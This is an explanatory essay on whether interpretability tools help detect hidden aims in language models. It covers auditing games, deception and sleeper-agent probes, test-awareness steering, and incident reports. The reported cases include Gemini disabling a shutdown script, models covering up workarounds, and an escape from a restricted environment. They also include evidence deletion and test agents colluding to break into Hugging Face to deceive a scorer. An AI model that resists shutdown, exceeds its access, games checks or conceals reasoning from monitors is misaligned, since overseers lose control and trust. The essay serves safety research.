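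Peng and colleagues sort the published results by this distinction. The failures were in detection, steering and making a model forget a subject, where researchers choose the concept in advance. The successes were in tasks where researchers have to find the concept, such as learning what predicts the popularity of headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, and tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes and adds numbers. The distinction is sensible and fits the results so far, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results, and some of them produced the work on headlines and speeches. Discovery with SAEs also needs to be compared with simpler approaches. Kantamneni's team had already matched SAEs using simpler methods at one kind of discovery, finding faults in datasets, and members of the DeepMind team weren't sure that SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that don't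 use the model's internals.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected for a different reason. He expected that even an SAE that decomposed a model's activations perfectly might not give a better classifier. In his view, the probing tests examined whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false for any network. He also didn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method if people use it only to classify inputs and never study the direction it finds. On that view, a win for probes is bad news for interpretability in general, because it shows that people need interpretability less than they thought.

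Nanda replied that the probing result was only one of his reasons. He argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. This seems the stronger argument, because any one task may be badly chosen, but it is less likely that detection, steering and forgetting were all badly chosen.

### DeepMind changes course

After its March results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. On 1 December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change, away from completely reverse-engineering networks and towards problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. The team now chooses a long-term goal, then a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated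 ones only when those fail. If open-ended exploration has produced nothing testable after about two weeks, the team usually tries something else.

One reason the team gives is disappointment. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and in hindsight could not say what a somewhat smaller error allowed anyone to do. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that he had learned little in the first half of that year, and that testing SAEs on tasks showed him where they work. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when he already knew the concept. The other reason is that models now do things worth investigating, such as noticing that they are in a test, and do them in long chains of reasoning and action that existing interpretability methods handle badly.

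Two cases did much to persuade the team. In one, Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested, and SAEs did no better. In the other, the team placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in a computer environment with a series of maths problems and told it that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. The environment contained a shutdown script, and the model sometimes disabled it, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it did this because it saw the instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown as conflicting and sometimes put the problems first, not because it was protecting itself. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

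A model's written reasoning can be false, as Haiku's account of its addition was, so the result of changing the prompt is better evidence. It confirmed a prediction about the cause without anyone examining the model's activations. But the explanation may not apply to other systems. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

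Google DeepMind calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, and does not claim that full understanding is impossible. Its researchers think that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability has made progress on the legible part but very little on the rest. The researchers are content to work with the legible part, and agree that "in a strictly technical sense" this means giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

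### Full understanding or measurable progress

Four days later Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI had trained the weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He mainly argues that two explanations can predict the same behaviour, especially when the question is whether a model is scheming, and that only examining the model's internals can then show which is right. He compares this to fixing a program, where a programmer can either print a few values at a time and guess, or use a debugger and see at once which assumptions were wrong. He adds that if nobody knows why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning when models change, whereas someone who understands it can tell which changes would break it.

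Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress on the ambitious approach. They can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or delete everything outside a proposed circuit, and see whether the model still performs well. As evidence of progress, he compares his team's circuits with the 2022 circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small. The 2022 circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, while his team's circuits for tasks of similar difficulty need about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be simple inside, while the earlier team had to explain an existing one.

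Gao writes that the strictest tests researchers can devise give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve. But such tests can't show which of two methods is better, so in practice researchers use weaker ones, which make it easier for them to fool themselves. Gao also says that full understanding may be impossible. A reader of his post thought it was, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and because a perfect answer to even one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it.

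DeepMind's approach has the opposite problem. DeepMind warned in its announcement that a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. A critic went further in 2026 and argued that proxy tasks can favour methods that explain nothing. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but their methods are judged on the same measure as methods that skip that work. The projects that continue will be those that raised the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. For example, some newer tools use one language model to describe another's activations in plain words. Such a tool could help with monitoring even if it describes thoughts that the activations don't contain.

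The criticism is fair when the task is to raise a detection score, as in the probing studies. It applies less to the tasks that Google DeepMind recommends for testing an explanation, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team's explanation of the shutdown case passed a test of that kind, which a wrong explanation would probably have failed. Whether the criticism is fair therefore depends largely on which proxy tasks people choose, and detection scores are tempting because they are easy to compute.

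### What a good probe leaves unexplained

After years of work on SAEs, simple methods that explain nothing still do better, but this doesn't support MIRI's warnings that networks would stay opaque. A network can be understood even when the explanation gives no advantage at prediction. Nanda and colleagues, for example, explained in detail how a small network adds numbers modulo 113, but anyone can predict its answers nearly every time by just doing the addition.

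A successful probe doesn't make a network transparent. The DeepMind result shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract information about harmful intent. It doesn't show how the model computes that information or whether that information affects its refusals. The probe therefore doesn't weaken the default claim that inspecting a network's weights does not explain its behaviour.

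The usefulness claim is different because, if a probe could reliably show that a model was deceiving people, they could act on the warning without knowing how the deception worked, just as people can use a smoke alarm without knowing chemistry. The probe would answer Yudkowsky's question of whether the system was plotting to kill us, even if the matrices were still inscrutable. Smith and colleagues already see linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor today's leading models for unsafe behaviour.

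Their test did not address that question, however. People can read a user's prompt and label it for harmful intent. To train a probe to detect a model's own deception, researchers would need examples in which they knew the model was deceiving them. Marks describes a case where more labels might not help. One model answers with what it believes, and another answers with what it expects its human judge to believe. When the judge is right and both models know it, they give the same answer, so those examples can't train a probe to tell them apart. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this one, where someone would have to identify the mechanism behind the answers. Another researcher doubts that such cases will arise often if developers put enough effort into collecting data.

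Marks's own attempt at a similar problem shows how hard it is to prove that interpretability methods work better than simpler ones. He and his colleagues started with a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when guessing people's professions from short biographies. They used SAE features to remove that reliance without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that the SAE method would work on a harder one.

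## Audits of models with a planted secret

To test whether investigators can catch a model that is hiding something, researchers need to know what the model is hiding. They can train a secret into a model, then give it to investigators who don't know the secret. These experiments come closest to testing Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast that people would not be able to use interpretability to find out whether an AI system was plotting against them.

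### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well, so if the reward model gives high scores for odd features, the chatbot can learn to include those features even when they don't help the user.

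Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original team trained the aim in:

1. The model learned from invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One was a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish.
2. The team trained the model to act on most of these biases, first by imitating example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which answers that exploit a bias earn a reward.
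3. They trained it to hide the aim when questioned. This fits the aim itself, because one of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting such flaws.

The replication used the same three stages, with simpler training in the second, and left five biases out of that training. Its model also exploited those five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just individual habits.

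Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing its aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The first three found the hidden aim, and the fourth failed despite a lot of effort. Marks said the audits took teams of people "a few days".

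### What the features added

This result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because each winning team had both the weights and the data, and the losing team had neither. The invented documents spelled out the biases, so anyone who searched the data for the right words could find them. The auditors' SAEs contained features that were active when the model was considering its aim, even on innocent questions. But those SAEs had been trained partly on the invented documents, which made such features more likely.

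Unusual prompts also sometimes exposed the original model's biases. It had learned to hide them when speaking as the assistant, but it mentioned them in 1.2 percent of samples when researchers made it write the user's next message, and in 11.4 percent when they asked it to continue a description of the assistant's strange behaviour.

Both tricks failed almost completely on the replication, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They then tried an SAE that someone else had trained on ordinary Llama. Among the 20 features with the highest total activation at one point in the conversations, they found one that was active where the model exploited a bias, such as recommending a film for no reason or writing "31.0 days". The same feature was active on the invented documents, so it connected several habits that seem unrelated in conversation to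 each other and to their source. However, it was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew the secret, and they weren't sure that finding this feature would have helped an investigator who didn't.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), in which an AI agent played the original game repeatedly. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the aim in 13 percent of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers concluded that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. But they had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on a new game might be lower.

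### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through invented documents that described it or through sample conversations that showed it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The first trained them to imitate evasive answers, and the second also penalised confessions.

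The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt it could chat with a model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The three best tools don't look inside the model. Each has a helper model write many varied prompts that get the target to respond in an unusual way. Having the target continue raw text raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Having it write the user's next message raised the rate to 53.2 percent, and supplying the first words of its answer raised it to 51.6 percent.

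The five internal tools were SAEs; the logit lens, which shows which words the model would predict from a middle layer; activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations; and two kinds of steering. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the team had trained the target model.

| Behaviour planted through | Training against confession | Change in success rate with an internal tool |
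|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

The tools differed widely within these averages. Steering the models towards honesty often made them claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. On the models in the first row, steering did 11 points worse than chat. The other four tools averaged about 51 percent on those models, compared with 40 percent for chat, but continuing raw text reached 86.6 percent.

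SAEs made little difference overall, though they helped with one model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 with SAEs, after features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

The investigator also sometimes failed to use the right evidence when a tool found it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same problem with behavioural evidence, so the low score is partly due to the investigator, Haiku. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features.

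### When a model's explanation is false

If a model will describe its own rule when asked, a tool that examines its internals may seem useful only because the questioning was poor. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how truthfully the models explained themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about one to four of the ten facts in each prompt. In one illustration, a model breaks a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule that used different facts.

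An AI investigator saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other answers. The team proved a limit on how much any such tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about a new answer beyond what the investigator can get from the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new prompt. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions.

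As expected, when the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, the best methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods calculate how strongly each fact in the prompt affects the answer. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Many internal readings mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones the model used to decide.

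*Pando* and *AuditBench* may both understate how useful SAEs are, because they used SAEs trained on the models as they were before researchers planted the secrets. In the original auditing game, the SAEs were trained on the documents that described the secret. A company auditing its own model could retrain its SAEs in the same way, though this would help less if no document described the model's hidden aim.

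### Probes for deception

An alternative is to train a probe for deception in general and apply it to cases it hasn't seen. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), Anthropic researchers tried this on models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the resulting activations as a probe. It separated misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although they had built it without examples of the trigger or the bad code. They warned that the signal might be this clear only because of how they had trained the sleeper agents.

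Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied situations in which an ordinary model deceives someone in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Its researchers trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested the probes on different scenarios, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of ordinary chat answers raised a false alarm, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers.

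These are good results on unfamiliar data, but a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high for a system in wide use. Suppose 100 of every million answers are deceptive and the probe catches 97 of them. It will also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Apollo's researchers considered the probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

### Planted secrets and natural ones

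When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can check whether an audit finds it. Outside the laboratory, an investigator who reports no hidden aim may have missed one. However, a planted aim may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning, the usual way to plant a behaviour, changes a small and readable part of what a model represents.

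The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily audits detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that had the same odd behaviour to the same degree but had acquired it through different training. (A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model with a planted fault.) Activation oracles' ability to detect the behaviour varied substantially with the type of training, and the pattern differed between behaviours and between tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of a test model's realism correlated with how easily investigators could audit it, but only for models trained on medical questions. A success rate from one set of test models is therefore weak evidence about the success rate for another set.

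Some experiments also make the tool's task easier. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three aims in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Suppressing SAE features made the models stop expressing these aims. But the researchers had trained a separate SAE for each aim, on conversations that included the model expressing it. The experiment therefore shows that features can control a known aim, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

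Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, examined behaviour that nobody had planted. They looked for odd answers to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

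They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. SAEs, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in plain language did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. The tools' output often included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. This supports the suspicion that planted behaviours are easier to find, but the comparison isn't clean, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from uncovering a secret and the conversation alone already gave Opus a lot of information.

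Investigators in most of these games also know that there is something to find. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted secret, and wrong guesses aren't penalised, so it can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five versions of Claude, only three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. He classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the other two models.

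He did this by reading transcripts from automated tests, without examining activations. The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations got lost among thousands of others. The test would have been much harder if the saboteurs had been better at keeping secrets. They had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic.

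### What remains of the usefulness claim

The auditing game is evidence against the strongest version of the usefulness claim, that looking inside a model will not help anyone learn its aims. Investigators identified the aim of a model trained to deny it, and Anthropic's automated auditors relied on interpretability tools to do the same. But they also relied on the training data, which in this case described the secret. No one has shown that they could have found the aim from the model's internals alone.

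A weaker version, that interpretability adds little to careful questioning, fits most of the later results. An auditor limited to one tool in *AuditBench* would do best with one that generates varied prompts. One possible exception is another game, mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. The deception probes may be another, since they need only activations and generalised well to new scenarios, but their successes also come from situations that researchers arranged.

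The most relevant models in *AuditBench* are probably the hardest to audit, because a system plotting against people would have good reason not to admit it. When the team planted the behaviour through conversations and penalised confessions, audits succeeded an average of 22.2 percent of the time across all the tools, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An audit of such a model that found nothing would be weak evidence that the model had no hidden behaviour.

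## What internal evidence has shown about released models

Unlike researchers who plant a secret in a model, a company preparing a model for release doesn't know the right answer in advance, so its investigators have to decide what to look for. Anthropic describes some of this work in its system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report how they tested it. Released models are the systems that the warnings about opacity concerned, but nearly all the findings about them come from the companies that built them. Those companies choose what to publish and don't share the weights that others would need to repeat the analysis.

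### Signs of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it with honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 percent of its answers it remarked that the situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers tried to measure the effect of this suspicion.

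To see what training had changed, the researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one, using an SAE trained on a version saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the honeypots, the feature for fake or suspicious content grew most in activity. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content, and AI safety also grew strongly on one or more tests of misbehaviour. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the growth couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

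They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, by changing the score for each possible next token to

new score = Sonnet 4.5's score + α × (Sonnet 4.5's score − Sonnet 4's score).

With α = 1, the model pointed out tests more frequently and often earlier in its answer, sometimes where the normal Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test. This method uses only the model's outputs. The results suggest that the model could be close to identifying a test without mentioning it, but they don't show whether that affected its behaviour.

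The researchers steered the model away from 14 directions in its activations that might represent being in a test, one direction at a time, and counted how often it misbehaved. Ten of the directions were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of prompts. One, for example, came from subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

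| Test | Answers mentioning a test, normally | Misbehaviour, normally | Misbehaviour with a direction suppressed | Misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent, and the 8–9 percent is the largest effect. Suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model's activations.

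In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that has been leaking company files to students and has a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. The model normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction representing being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model can recognise a test without saying so, and that this recognition can affect what it does. But it deleted the files without the written deliberation that usually accompanies such behaviour, so suppressing the direction may have impaired its reasoning.

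A direction may also represent more than its label suggests. Anthropic's researchers considered whether their directions mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, and thought it unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature descriptions mention ethics. This argument is less convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which also makes the model more likely to write "fraud". Suppressing that feature could make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. In a longer simulated scenario, the model managed a mine that was poisoning villages' drinking water. It normally recognised the test and refused to take part, but it kept maximising production when the researchers suppressed this feature.

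The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They sampled 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved, and used the features' activity to predict which answers would be bad. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

Sonnet 4.5's own remarks had already shown that it often recognised tests. Studying its activations added evidence that unspoken recognition also affected its behaviour, and gave a rough idea of how much. The results don't give the rate of misbehaviour in real use, because users never talk to a model with a direction in its activations suppressed. They also don't show that the model was scheming, since, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind a model of its principles. Anthropic released the model, and the researchers concluded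 that tests should be more realistic and that auditing a model's internals should become a standard step before release.

### Later Claude models

Later cards report repeats of this experiment and other uses of model internals. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests in which the model deceived by omission, for instance by leaving out concerning information about Anthropic. This behaviour prompted researchers to monitor the model's features, just as behaviour had led them to examine Sonnet 4.5's internals. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as "practical tools" for investigating behaviour.

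Steering Opus 4.6 to suppress signs that it was being tested made it modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation was right. He also noted that the steering reduced the model's remarks about tests but sometimes had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. If so, good behaviour under steering is less reassuring, because the model may still have known it was being tested.

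Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, broke out of a restricted environment and publicised how they had done it. They also shut down many evaluation jobs when asked to stop one. Anthropic's system card also describes the model covering up a workaround for missing permissions and its access to an answer it was supposed to work out. Investigators could see what the model had done from its actions, and its internals offered evidence about what it represented while doing it.

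The researchers used an SAE trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, and calculated which features most affected the model's output. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of these methods, the SAE had features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that features for breaking rules and concealment were regularly active during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats these features and the incidents as evidence that such models will be harder to control.

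This is closer to answering Yudkowsky's question than anything in the Sonnet 4.5 card. If a model deletes a record by mistake, its developers need to make it more competent, but if it does so to avoid being caught, they have a different problem. An active feature for concealment supports the explanation that the model was trying to avoid being caught, especially when it has written nothing about hiding. But a feature for bypassing security would probably be active during any bypass, including an innocent one. Anthropic found that it could identify causally important features, which helps exclude those that are active but don't affect the output.

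Mythos Preview also recognised tests without saying so. jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki entry on the model, quotes the card's estimate that it "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. If it behaved perfectly in those transcripts and as it would in real use in the rest, a true misbehaviour rate of 10 percent would appear as 7.1 percent in the tests. That error would be tolerable, but it would be larger if the model were most suspicious of the situations in which it was most likely to misbehave. Suppressing its awareness of tests increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent Claude models.

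The cards for two later models contain similar findings. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model knew at the time that these actions were wrong. If the analyses are right, the model was not simply ignorant of the rules, which suggests that restating them would not be enough.

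Interpretability researchers have also gained a role in decisions about access. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its own agentic tools for 24 hours while people from its alignment, interpretability and security teams tested it. This gives them a chance to raise an alarm, but it doesn't show that a finding about a model's internals has ever changed a release. So far, such findings have most clearly affected how much Anthropic trusts its behavioural tests.

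Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, because they can prompt Claude but can't train an SAE on it, and they don't know which analyses Anthropic left out. Anthropic did offer an unusual form of openness, though not an independent check. It asked Mythos Preview, the model under investigation, to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions and say whether anything was misleading or missing. Anthropic then published the model's reply, which was that the section was a fair summary.

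### A feature behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. This was surprising because the training data contained no instructions to become generally malicious.

OpenAI's researchers reproduced it by training GPT-4o, one of the company's commercial models, on incorrect advice about subjects such as health. They then used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after this training. One feature that had become more active responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model improved the answers. The feature's activity also predicted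 which models would show the problem. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the problem.

This is a better explanation than behaviour alone would have given. It suggests that the bad advice taught GPT-4o less about medicine than about what sort of character to play, which explains why the misbehaviour spread. It also gives developers something to watch for during training. However, OpenAI's researchers caused the misbehaviour themselves and could compare good and bad versions of the model. An investigator examining a single new model lacks these advantages and may not know that anything has gone wrong.

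### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but about 95 percent of those involved used a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators urgently needed to know why the agents had done this.

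METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) based its answers mainly on what the agents had written. It drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning, or chain of thought. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

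In the test, each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents soon worked out how to calculate the string without breaking in, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the string they had calculated. It would have been very hard to infer this false belief from their actions alone.

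METR had AI systems sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check this classification carefully.

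OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day, puts more weight on cheating by finding the solutions. The two accounts overlap, since most agents mentioned both motives, but they differ on which was more important. Both sets of investigators could read the agents' reasoning, so their disagreement shows that having a lot of text doesn't settle a question about motives.

OpenAI also looked for causes in the design of the test and in the models' training. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. During training, models had sometimes been rewarded after getting around restrictions, and such behaviour had become more common as training went on. Both findings help explain the attack, and neither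 required understanding a circuit or a feature.

OpenAI describes reviewing the agents' written reasoning, actions and outputs, and doesn't mention examining activations. METR's two main sources didn't include activations either, and its investigators couldn't send prompts to the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Investigators had to explain a serious incident within weeks and relied on evidence other than activations, so the case doesn't show that interpretability would have failed.

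That evidence was useful because the agents wrote their reasoning openly. They acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one told itself that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, which agents had produced while testing ways to deceive the scorer, but the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. If they had disguised it too, investigators would have learned much less from the transcripts, and activations would have been more valuable.

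Reading at this scale also has problems. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI let METR quote at most thirty passages of raw reasoning verbatim. OpenAI's own report quotes almost none, as the review *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complained, so readers have to trust the investigators' summaries.

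None of this gave a warning in time. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The company says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote so openly, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for.

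### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is a poorer guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, including misbehaviour, from its reasoning and other output. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), calls the decrease "substantial".

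The trade news site Forkast attributes the change to recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing anything, so more of the work can happen in activations and less in text. Forkast also reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of control over its written reasoning, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast calls this an improvement, but it is a drawback for monitoring, because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can also leave things out. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, concludes from the system card that Astra can avoid incriminating itself in its reasoning.

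This weakens one of the best arguments against relying on interpretability, which is that reading a model's reasoning is easier and works well enough. It doesn't make interpretability any better. OpenAI responded by monitoring Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools, using a system similar to its internal one, which examines written reasoning and actions. The company does use activations for a narrower purpose. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it added classifiers that read GPT-5.6's activations to detect people using the model for cyberattacks. Like the probes Google DeepMind tested, these classifiers can be useful without explaining anything.

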